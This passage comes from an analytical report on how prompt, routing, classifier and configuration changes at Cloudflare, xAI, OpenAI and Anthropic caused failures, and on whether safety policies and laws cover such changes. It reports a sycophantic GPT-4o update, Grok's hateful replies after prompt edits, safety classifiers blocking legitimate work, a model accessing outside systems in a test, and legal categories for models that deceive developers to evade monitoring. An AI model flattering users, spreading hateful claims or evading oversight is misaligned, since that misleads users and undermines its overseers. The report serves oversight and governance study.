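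The programme required Cloudflare's engineers to change many delicate parts of the network within a few months, and each change could introduce a new fault. But the February outage is weak evidence against the programme as a whole, because it affected some customers of one service, whereas the faults the programme addressed had disrupted much of the network.

In January, an error in an automated routing policy caused a smaller failure in which a router in Miami leaked some prefixes, according to a summary by Cloudflare.

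### Later outages in 2026

*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), published on 3 December, lists Cloudflare only for an outage in February. That is encouraging, but seven months without a repeat is not strong evidence that the repairs worked, because December's fault had gone unnoticed for years.

Configuration played a part in some failures at other companies. *Microsoft's Californian outage* (Cooter, 2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud services in the western United States failed for five hours in July after routes were accidentally removed from network equipment. In October a cable fault cut the main power supply to a Google data centre in London. According to Haranas, power did not return immediately because Google had misconfigured the controller that manages the supply. That mistake resembles a latent fault, but a power failure, rather than new data, triggered it.

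Microsoft had a much larger outage on 12 November 2026, which disrupted Outlook, Teams and other services. According to Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, the cause was a defect in a software change that Microsoft had begun to roll out in July. The change had run worldwide for over three months without trouble. Microsoft had missed the defect in testing because its test laboratories used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in an important network gateway stopped responding.

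Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the load that triggered this incident to three conditions that coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft had moved Teams traffic to the affected servers, and North American use was at its peak. The servers would have handled the load without the defect.

Staging configuration files would not have prevented this. Even a canary for the Teams move might have missed the problem, because traffic rose about 15 hours before the outage and the servers kept working until the daily peak. Code that has passed a staged rollout can fail under unfamiliar traffic as well as on unfamiliar data.

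Some configuration incidents occur because changes spread too slowly. On 25 November 2026, Cloudflare reported a minor incident in which certain firewall changes by customers were slow to take effect (APIStatus.watch, *Cloudflare incident on Nov 25, 2026*, 2026).

### The classifier's feature list

The November outage is the closest of the three in 2025 to an AI company's situation, because the faulty file listed the inputs of a machine learning classifier. CrowdStrike shipped its machine learning models only in tested sensor releases, but Cloudflare replaced that list every five minutes and sent each new version to its whole network at once.

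Cloudflare sent the file out as configuration. In its repair plan, it described the same event as "an automatic update to our Bot Management classifier", and in May it called the event a failed rollout of a machine learning classifier. The later descriptions are better because a classifier's output depends on its inputs as well as on what it has learned. Changing the list of inputs can therefore change which visitors a website blocks, even if nobody retrains the model.

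The comparison is limited because an overlong list of any kind could have stopped the proxy, and the model had not learned anything wrong. The older proxy's failure is more relevant to AI, because that proxy kept answering requests while giving every visitor the same useless score.

A monitoring system that only counted error pages could have missed the fault in the older proxy, because catching it required tracking the scores. If 30% of requests normally receive a low score, a jump to 100% on the first servers to get a new file is easy to detect. But if the file lost only one useful feature and the share rose to 31%, an ordinary change in traffic could explain the increase. Engineers would then need to run the old and new lists on the same requests, including some from visitors already known to be people or bots, and compare the results.

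## Prompt, routing and default changes that failed at AI companies, 2025 to 2026

An AI product with a bad system prompt usually fails without an obvious error, as Cloudflare's older proxy did. It keeps producing fluent answers, so somebody has to notice that they have changed. In several of the cases at xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic since the start of 2025, users noticed before the company did.

### Grok's system prompt, February and May 2025

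xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on Musk's social network X. In February 2025, shortly after the release of Grok 3, an X user asked it to print the instructions it followed when deciding who spread the most disinformation on X. The list included an order to ignore "all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to eWeek.

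Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said an employee had added the line without "asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. Babuschkin did not say how long it had been in use or how many people had received answers based on it.

Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked publicly whether people could change Grok's system prompt without review, VentureBeat reported. Babuschkin's remarks leave the answer unclear. He said an employee had pushed the change without asking anybody, which suggests that approval wasn't required, but eWeek also reported him as saying that code reviewers had missed the change. The reviewers may have approved it without noticing the line, or they may never have looked at it even though they were supposed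 to.

Babuschkin said "the system is working as it should", because xAI let users read Grok's prompt and they had found the problem. He did not announce a new control. Public prompts give a company many unpaid reviewers, but these reviewers see a change only after it has reached everyone, so they can shorten a failure but not prevent one.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The bot began replying to unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that courts and human rights groups dispute. One person who asked about a picture of a dog got a long reply about the killing of white farmers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The episode lasted several hours, according to Platformer's *Great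 Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

xAI restored the earlier prompt and called the change unauthorised. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, the company wrote that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". It did not say who had done this or how.

By May, xAI required prompt changes to be reviewed, but its systems still let someone put a change into production without a review. The two-person approval that Google's engineers recommended is meant to prevent this. xAI promised additional checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and promised a team to deal with bad answers around the clock.

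The altered prompt may have had a wider effect than its author intended. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The prompt had reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives in general, and The Decoder suggested that Grok had applied this instruction to the Holocaust. xAI did not confirm the connection. If the instruction did cause the Holocaust response, a reviewer who was thinking only about South Africa could have missed that risk.

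A published prompt also shows outsiders only some of what shapes a model's answers. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder inferred that xAI might be steering Grok by other means, such as further training.

### Old instructions in a code update, July 2025

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of the code behind the Grok bot. According to the company's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update unexpectedly brought back instructions that xAI had stopped using. The next day the bot posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without provocation, and called itself "MechaHitler". Staff noticed bad replies that morning, and xAI disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16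 hours.

Staff traced the behavior to a few lines through experiments that included ablation, removing parts of a system to see what each part does. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". xAI concluded that these lines made Grok repeat any hatred already present in a thread. The instruction about tone would look harmless to most reviewers, and it probably was harmless when Grok replied to a post about a subject like football.

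*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) pointed to a different change, xAI's update to Grok's published instructions over the holiday weekend before the failure. The update told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The timing supports xAI's account, since the worst replies came within a day of the code update. But the published instruction pushed Grok in the same direction, so both changes may have contributed.

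If xAI's explanation is right, this was the reverse of the CrowdStrike failure. CrowdStrike sent out data that its released code could not handle, whereas xAI changed its code and unintentionally altered the bot's instructions. Requiring approval for every edit to the prompt would probably not have helped, because the instructions could change without one. Publishing the prompt on GitHub would not have helped either, if the published file contained only the instructions xAI meant to send. A better safeguard would have been to test the complete instructions, as the software assembled them, on a sample of real threads, including offensive ones. xAI did not say what tests the update had passed. It responded to the failure by removing the old code, restructuring the system and publishing the new prompt.

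### OpenAI's GPT-4o update and its overnight patch

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then answered most questions in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. Unlike the Grok failures, this one began with a newly trained model that had been through the company's evaluations.

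OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes those evaluations. The new version passed automated tests in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and it met the company's safety standard. Experts also spent time talking to it. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it, which is unsurprising because it flattered them.

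Some of the experts had felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had reacted well. A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, since such ratings can reward agreeable answers. The A/B test had much the same weakness, because it also relied on whether people liked the answers.

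OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night staff changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began rolling back to the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025) published the wording before and after the patch in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Even an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, at first mistook the fault in the model for a fault in the original system prompt. OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe was not the cause and that the new prompt was a stopgap during the rollback.

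The patch showed that OpenAI could change the behavior of a product with 500 million weekly users in one night by rewriting a few sentences. OpenAI described no evaluation of the new wording. Using a fast route was sensible, since the alternative was another day or more of flattery. It is unclear whether OpenAI had an emergency path for such changes.

OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with behavior, such as deception, unreliability or a flawed personality, even when A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and said it would announce subtle updates along with their known limitations. It wrote that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch", but it made these promises about model updates and did not extend them to changes in the system prompt.

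### Which model answers a question in ChatGPT

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, an automatic router assigned each question to one of several versions of the model, and an optional "thinking" mode handled harder questions, according to VentureBeat. The router failed on the first day. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, said it was out of action "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. The models had not changed, but users judged GPT-5 by whichever version the router chose for them, so an evaluation of the best version could not have predicted how good it would seem to them.

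Altman did not say what had broken, which tests it had passed or how many questions it affected. He promised to show people which model was answering and to make the thinking mode easier to select. He also said that OpenAI was adjusting how the router chose between models, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. OpenAI was changing a routing rule one day after launch, in a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and Altman did not mention how it would test the change.

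Seven weeks later OpenAI changed the routing again. It had announced on 2 September that it would route conversations showing "acute distress" differently. On 27 September a user, lex-au, published evidence in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* that ChatGPT was sending some messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the next day that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models for a single message on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

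The Decoder noted that these topics covered more conversations than the original announcement had suggested. ChatGPT did not name the model that had answered unless the user asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o objected to the switching and could not turn it off.

Users complained about behavior that OpenAI intended, and nothing suggests that the safety router malfunctioned. Sending a distressed person to a more careful model may well have been right. The case still shows that customers may have to find out for themselves when a company switches the model behind a conversation.

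### Misrouted requests at Anthropic, August and September 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of computer chip. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three separate faults made Claude's answers worse in the summer of 2025.

On 5 August a routing error began to send some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up these servers for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts, and they gave worse answers to ordinary requests. The error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

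About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A small error rate can affect many people when each of them sends many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 50 would have about a one in three chance of being affected at least once. In practice, once one of a person's messages had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people were affected much more often than average.

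The other two faults began in the last week of August. A wrong configuration on one group of servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic reversed it on 2 September, eight days after deploying it. The other fault appeared when the company released new code for choosing the next word in an answer. Engineers also removed a workaround added in December 2024, because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. This fault sometimes made Claude discard the most probable next word.

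Anthropic had more checks than CrowdStrike had for its content. It normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance tests, had engineers try the results, and released changes to a canary group first. These checks missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still passes the test. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they struggled to find examples of bad answers.

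Users had started to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the complaints it usually received. It opened an investigation late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, its engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. They deployed a routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, and finished rolling it out to Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September.

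For 24 of those days, the error affected less than 1% of Sonnet 4 requests, about the share that a small canary group would receive. A canary that small would have been useful if Anthropic could have detected that the answers were worse. CrowdStrike could have counted the computers that stopped reporting, but Anthropic's servers were all still running and responding to requests.

Anthropic did not say which of its usual checks it ran on the load-balancing change. It may have checked only whether the servers could handle the traffic, which is the usual concern with load balancing. Its main remedy was to run quality tests continuously on the live service, which can catch a change that nobody expects to affect quality. It also developed more sensitive tests, added one for unexpected characters, and planned better tools for investigating complaints without reading private conversations.

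OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, had a similar symptom. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, an investigation of user complaints, traced answers that switched language mid-sentence to a subtle bug in the software around the model. The bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Because the fault was in code, it is not evidence that OpenAI exempted configuration from its checks.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

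Seven months after the routing error, Claude Code users again complained that the product had become worse, and Anthropic again found three causes: changes to a default setting, some code and the system prompt, all made within six and a half weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives an unusually clear comparison of how each change reached users.

The default was the "effort" setting, which controls how long Claude thinks before it answers. On 4 March Anthropic lowered it from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and gave slightly worse results. Anthropic announced the change inside the product, where users could choose a different level. Many users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The company tried to make the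 setting more visible, but most people left it at medium. On 7 April Anthropic restored the higher default.

Anthropic's tests had measured this effect as a small loss, which the company accepted for the sake of speed. Its users disagreed with that choice. They could switch to another setting, but that made little difference because anyone who never opened the menu still got the default.

The code change went out on 26 March. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again at every later step. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had made earlier choices, so it repeated itself and did odd things. The repeated deletion probably also used up customers' allowances faster.

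This bug had passed several human and automated code reviews, automated unit and end-to-end tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments had hidden it from people inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April, 15 days after release. The company later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant files, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

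On 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt because the model tended to be wordy. The instruction set a limit of 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Staff had tested the wording for several weeks and found no loss in their evaluations. Later, while investigating the complaints, they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

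Anthropic had added the line to suit one model, but two older models also received it. None of the three changes affected people who connected their own software directly to Claude. Each change reached a different group of the remaining users at a different time, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic did not publish how many users were affected.

Anthropic announced new controls. Every change to Claude Code's system prompt now has to go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, and staff continue to test the effect of individual lines. Instructions meant for one model should reach only that model. Any change that could make Claude less capable also gets a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout. More employees use the same version of Claude Code as the public, and new tools make prompt changes easier to review and audit.

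These measures closely resemble what CrowdStrike and Cloudflare did for their configuration. They imply that Anthropic had not run the broad evaluations on every prompt change. Anthropic had tested the length limit for weeks before release, but the test that exposed the problem took at most four days after release, so the company could have run it beforehand.

### Classifiers that blocked too much in 2026

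No AI company appears to have published a report that traces a failure to a change in a classifier list. The closest well-documented example is Cloudflare's faulty file, which belonged to a classifier of web traffic. Users of AI products have often complained about filters that block too much, but it is rarely clear from the complaints whether the company had changed a threshold, retrained the classifier or released one that was strict from the start.

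In February 2026 OpenAI was using classifiers to look for suspicious cybersecurity work in Codex and sending flagged requests from the new GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. In *Ask HN* (2026), a forum thread, one programmer noticed that the tool had become slow in the afternoon and found in its logs that GPT-5.2 was answering. The programmer later reported that the problem had returned after an identity check that was supposed to prevent it.

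In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI acknowledged that the system could flag legitimate work, and expected it to affect "a very small portion of traffic". OpenAI had already started rerouting requests, but only a test version of one Codex program notified users when it had switched models. The company planned to add notices to the others within days.

Two months later, users of Claude Opus 4.7 reported a surge in the number of harmless requests its updated usage-policy classifier blocked, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. The classifier came with a model release, so these reports do not show that Anthropic let the classifier skip the checks for a model release.

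Anthropic's next dispute, over disclosure, began on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that detected requests to help develop advanced AI models and made Claude less effective at them without telling the user. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic did describe this in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised within about two days and said it would make the limits visible. It told Fortune (2026) that users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

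Later that month, a new Anthropic classifier went through a stricter review than most software gets. After the US government placed export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic trained the classifier to block a technique for evading the model's safeguards. According to the Miami Herald, it stopped the technique more than 99% of the time, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested and approved the new safeguards before the controls were lifted on 30 June. Anthropic accepted that the classifier would block more ordinary programming requests. The company sends those requests to an older model and notifies the user.

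The failure closest to that of a classifier list involved Guardian, the automatic reviewer in Codex. On 9 July OpenAI released a version of Codex with a new prompt for Guardian. On 13 July it restored the previous policy after "rolling back a prompting regression", according to the release note quoted in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026). Like a classifier list, a reviewer's prompt determines what to allow, but it contains written instructions instead of categories and thresholds. The quoted note does not give the number of users affected or the tests that OpenAI ran before the release.

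### No review, bypassed review and tests that missed the effect

A bad change can reach users because the company requires no review, someone bypasses the review, or the tests miss the change's effect. The table sorts the failures by these three causes. It leaves out the safety router, the Codex rerouting and the hidden limits in Fable 5 because the companies introduced them on purpose.

| Failure | What changed | Review beforehand | Time to reversal or fix | How it got through |
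|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | System prompt | Accounts conflict | Not published | Possibly no review required |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Model | Evaluations, expert testing and an A/B test | 4 days until the rollback began, then about 24 hours | Tests missed the effect |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Required | Several hours | Somebody bypassed the review |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that restored old instructions | Not published | 16 hours | Unknown |
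| GPT-5 router, August 2025 | Not published | Not published | Part of a day | Unknown |
| Sonnet 4 routing, August 2025 | Routing, then load balancing | Normally evaluations and a canary | 30 days | Tests missed the effect |
| Claude Code effort, March 2026 | Default setting | Internal evaluations | 34 days | Tests found a small loss, which Anthropic accepted |
| Claude Code reasoning, March 2026 | Code | Code reviews, tests and internal use | 15 days | Tests missed the effect |
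| Claude Code length limit, April 2026 | System prompt | Several weeks of internal testing | 4 days | Tests missed the effect |
| Codex Guardian, July 2026 | Reviewer's prompt | Not published | 4 days | Unknown |

Among the AI failures, only the February change to Grok might reflect a deliberate exemption for content, like CrowdStrike's, and only if Babuschkin meant that the employee did not need anyone's approval. If reviewers saw the change but missed the line, it belongs with the cases where testing failed.

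The May change to Grok supports a weaker claim, that anyone with the right access can skip a review rule if the deployment system doesn't enforce it. xAI had such a rule, and afterward it promised stricter review. The useful part of that promise was that employees would no longer be able to skip review.

Anthropic tested the length limit in Claude Code's prompt for weeks, which is evidence against the idea that AI companies let prompts through unchecked. But the tests were narrower than the company later decided it needed. Anthropic's new rule for prompt changes is fairly good evidence that prompts were partly exempt from review, with lighter checks than other changes.

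The GPT-4o update and the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning do not support the claim. OpenAI put its update through the checks for a model and Anthropic put its code through the checks for code, but both changes still reached the public. The code bug also lasted almost four times as long as the bad line in the prompt. A company that only put its prompts through code review would therefore still be exposed to the most common failure in the table, tests that measured the wrong thing.

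The table is a poor guide to how often each failure occurs. Four of its ten rows come from Anthropic, largely because the company published two detailed reports on its own mistakes. For four of the other six, xAI and OpenAI either gave no information for the review column or gave conflicting accounts. A company that doesn't review its prompts would also have less to report, and perhaps less reason to publish a report at all.

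## Which changes company policies and laws treat as a new model

CrowdStrike applied most of its checks only to sensor releases, so a file that it did not class as software skipped them. The large AI companies have published safety frameworks that describe how they test their models for severe dangers and what protections they apply. California has required such documents since January 2026. Most duties in the frameworks and the law begin when a company releases a model, so changing only a prompt or a filter may not trigger them.

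Two invented examples help show where policies and laws draw the line. In the prompt change, a company adds a sentence to its chatbot's system prompt without telling anybody, and the chatbot starts to favour one side when people ask about rent control. In the filter change, the company has a classifier that scores every biology question for danger from 0 to 100 and blocks any that score above 30. The company raises that threshold to 60. Neither change alters the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

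### Triggers in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version in early December.

Under this policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released anything new. The report covers every model publicly available at the time. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. A similar duty applies to some models that only its own staff use.

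Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had a numerical trigger. From October 2024, the policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the methods, so tripling both counts as a ninefold increase. Anthropic had lengthened the interval from three months because frequent evaluations left too little time for thorough ones. Staff could calculate whether effective compute had increased fourfold, but they have to judge whether a model is "significantly more capable." Editing a prompt uses no training compute, so it could not have counted toward the fourfold increase either.

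Anthropic's policy names classifiers among the protections that the company promises to maintain. It does not mention system prompts or routing rules.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the most serious risks, uses two levels of capability. A system with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a system that reaches High must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. These rules may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version in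 August 2026, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI evaluates each model that the framework covers before deploying it, and "may from time to time" carry out "light touch" evaluations afterwards. Its examples of what might prompt one are the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risks may have materially changed. A change of prompt or filter could in principle provide such a reason, but because OpenAI says only that it "may" run these evaluations, it has not promised to run one every time.

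In the framework, OpenAI makes a firmer promise about models subject to EU law. It will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training that changes what the model can do, a serious incident, and riskier ways of using the model or building it into OpenAI's products. The last example makes this promise broader than Anthropic's rule on more capable models, because it can apply even when the model hasn't changed.

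OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice. This last exemption is standard in such documents, and METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, included a section for it in a template that any company can use.

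### Triggers in the law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) applies to developers of the most powerful models, with the most extensive requirements for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

The law does not define "substantially modified" and leaves each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A company could adopt a strict test that covers important changes to prompts and filters, or a lenient one that covers only retraining. The closest thing to such a test in OpenAI's governance framework is its two examples of when the company might re-evaluate a model. Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and keeps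 its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so a promise in the policy is not automatically a legal commitment.

The law also requires companies to tell the state about certain incidents within 15 days, according to Anthropic, which supported the bill. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
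- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this

Three of the four apply only after harm has occurred, and the fourth concerns the model's own conduct. None is a change the company made to a prompt or filter.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach, so it would probably give similar answers.

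The European Commission's guidelines are more specific about modification. A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Writing a new system prompt uses no training computing, so it falls below that threshold. The Commission treats the original developer's later changes as part of the same model's life, but the developer may still have to do further assessment because its duty to manage the model's risks continues after release. The practical test is then whether a change has undermined the reasons for accepting those risks, as in OpenAI's framework.

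GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, which may explain why both the frameworks and the laws are organised around models. Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would require companies to publish a document about each model at deployment and update it "if models are substantially modified". This would bring California's undefined phrase into national law.

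### The two changes under each text

The table gives the likely result for each change and the words on which it depends.

| Text | Prompt change on rent control | Looser biology filter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Nothing, because the model is not "significantly more capable" | Disclosure, if the change is among the "noteworthy changes" to Anthropic's protections |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Nothing, because one-sided answers on rent control do not create a "risk of severe harm" | Probably review, because safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" that risk |
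| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, including its EU duties | Probably nothing, because the model's capabilities "have not materially changed" | Review and an updated report, if the change has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting the risk |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing, unless the company considers the model "substantially modified" | The same, but the company may face a penalty if the change breaks its published framework |

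Even if Anthropic's policy applied to every prompt edit, a slanted answer about rent control would not be among the harms it addresses. The policy addresses catastrophic risks, which Anthropic defines as the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. Anthropic handles other concerns through its usage policy and its research on social effects.

There is a reasonable case for leaving such changes out. A company may edit its prompts every few days, mostly to fix the tone or formatting, and a formal risk assessment of each edit would take time from people who should be studying weapons and cyberattacks. CrowdStrike's detection rules raised the same difficulty. But if a policy on catastrophes leaves out political slant, the company's other published policies may not cover it either.

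OpenAI's governance framework comes closest, because it covers harmful manipulation. It defines this as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. If a company quietly slanted a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users in the weeks before an election, that would arguably meet the definition. But OpenAI has not yet set risk tiers for manipulation, and it describes its approach as exploratory. It believes monitoring after deployment may suit these risks better than evaluating a model beforehand.

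That makes sense if the danger comes from outsiders. When a propaganda group uses ChatGPT to write thousands of posts, OpenAI can look for the accounts involved, which no test of the model before release would have found. Such monitoring is much less useful if the slant comes from the company's own prompt, because every user's account would look normal.

One provision of Anthropic's policy might catch an employee who slanted a prompt without permission. Once AI can automate research, the company plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for signs of trouble, including suspicious behavior by staff. It is unclear whether a chatbot's prompt counts as critical development work, and the plan would do nothing about a prompt that managers had approved.

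The unauthorised prompt change that made Grok bring up South Africa in May 2025 doesn't fit any of the four kinds of incident in the California analysis either. If SB 53 had been in force then, xAI would probably not have had to report it.

The filter change is treated differently because of its subject. If the filter had blocked insults and the company had loosened it by the same amount, the result under all four texts would probably have been the same as for the prompt change. If the company had added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to answer every question about viruses in full, OpenAI would have had reason to believe that the model's risks had changed. Under OpenAI's wording, the treatment of a change depends on its effect, which is better than CrowdStrike's old division between code and content.

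### How much a looser filter matters

Raising the threshold lets the chatbot answer more questions from harmless users, but also more from dangerous ones. Suppose people ask it a million biology questions a day, and 20,000 score between 30 and 60. Of these, 19,990 come from students, patients and other harmless users, and ten come from people who want to make a weapon. If the company raises the threshold from 30 to 60, the chatbot starts answering all 20,000.

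Nobody outside the company can tell whether this is a good trade-off, because they don't know how many dangerous questions fall in that range, how much the model's answers would help the people asking, or whether some other protection would stop them. The company can only estimate the number of dangerous questions, since people who ask them try to make them look innocent.

Anthropic's policy puts some limits on such a trade. The company promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained using a written set of rules. If it departs from the protections described in a Risk Report, it must track noteworthy changes and report them, generally in a later Risk Report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

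These commitments have some value, but they do not require a new evaluation or anyone's approval before the threshold changes. A change made just after a Risk Report's cutoff could also go unreported for about seven months, because the cutoff may be up to 30 days before publication and the next report may come six months later. The reports are thorough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases its argument about misbehaving models on eight separate claims and has a detailed appendix on internal monitoring. Reports published twice a year are a good way to judge a company's overall safety, but they are poorly suited to catching a single change to a filter.

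OpenAI would have to complete a risk assessment before updating its report, but only if it found reasonable grounds to think the change had undermined its earlier reasoning. Staff who regard a new threshold as routine tuning might never consider whether it had. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, arranges the company's safeguards by stage: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Changing a threshold on a model that is already public does not move the model to another stage, so somebody has to recognise that the change needs attention.

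In California, the most likely consequence is indirect, because a company can face a monetary penalty for failing to keep the commitments in its framework. The state could act if the framework promised a particular standard of filtering and the looser filter no longer met it. A breach would be much harder to prove if the company had promised only appropriate safeguards.

### Anthropic's biology filter, August 2026

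A change of this kind took place two months after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. At launch, the company's classifiers blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, because its tests had shown that Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Starting with a very broad filter let Anthropic release the model weeks or months earlier than it otherwise could have, but it also frustrated many ordinary users.

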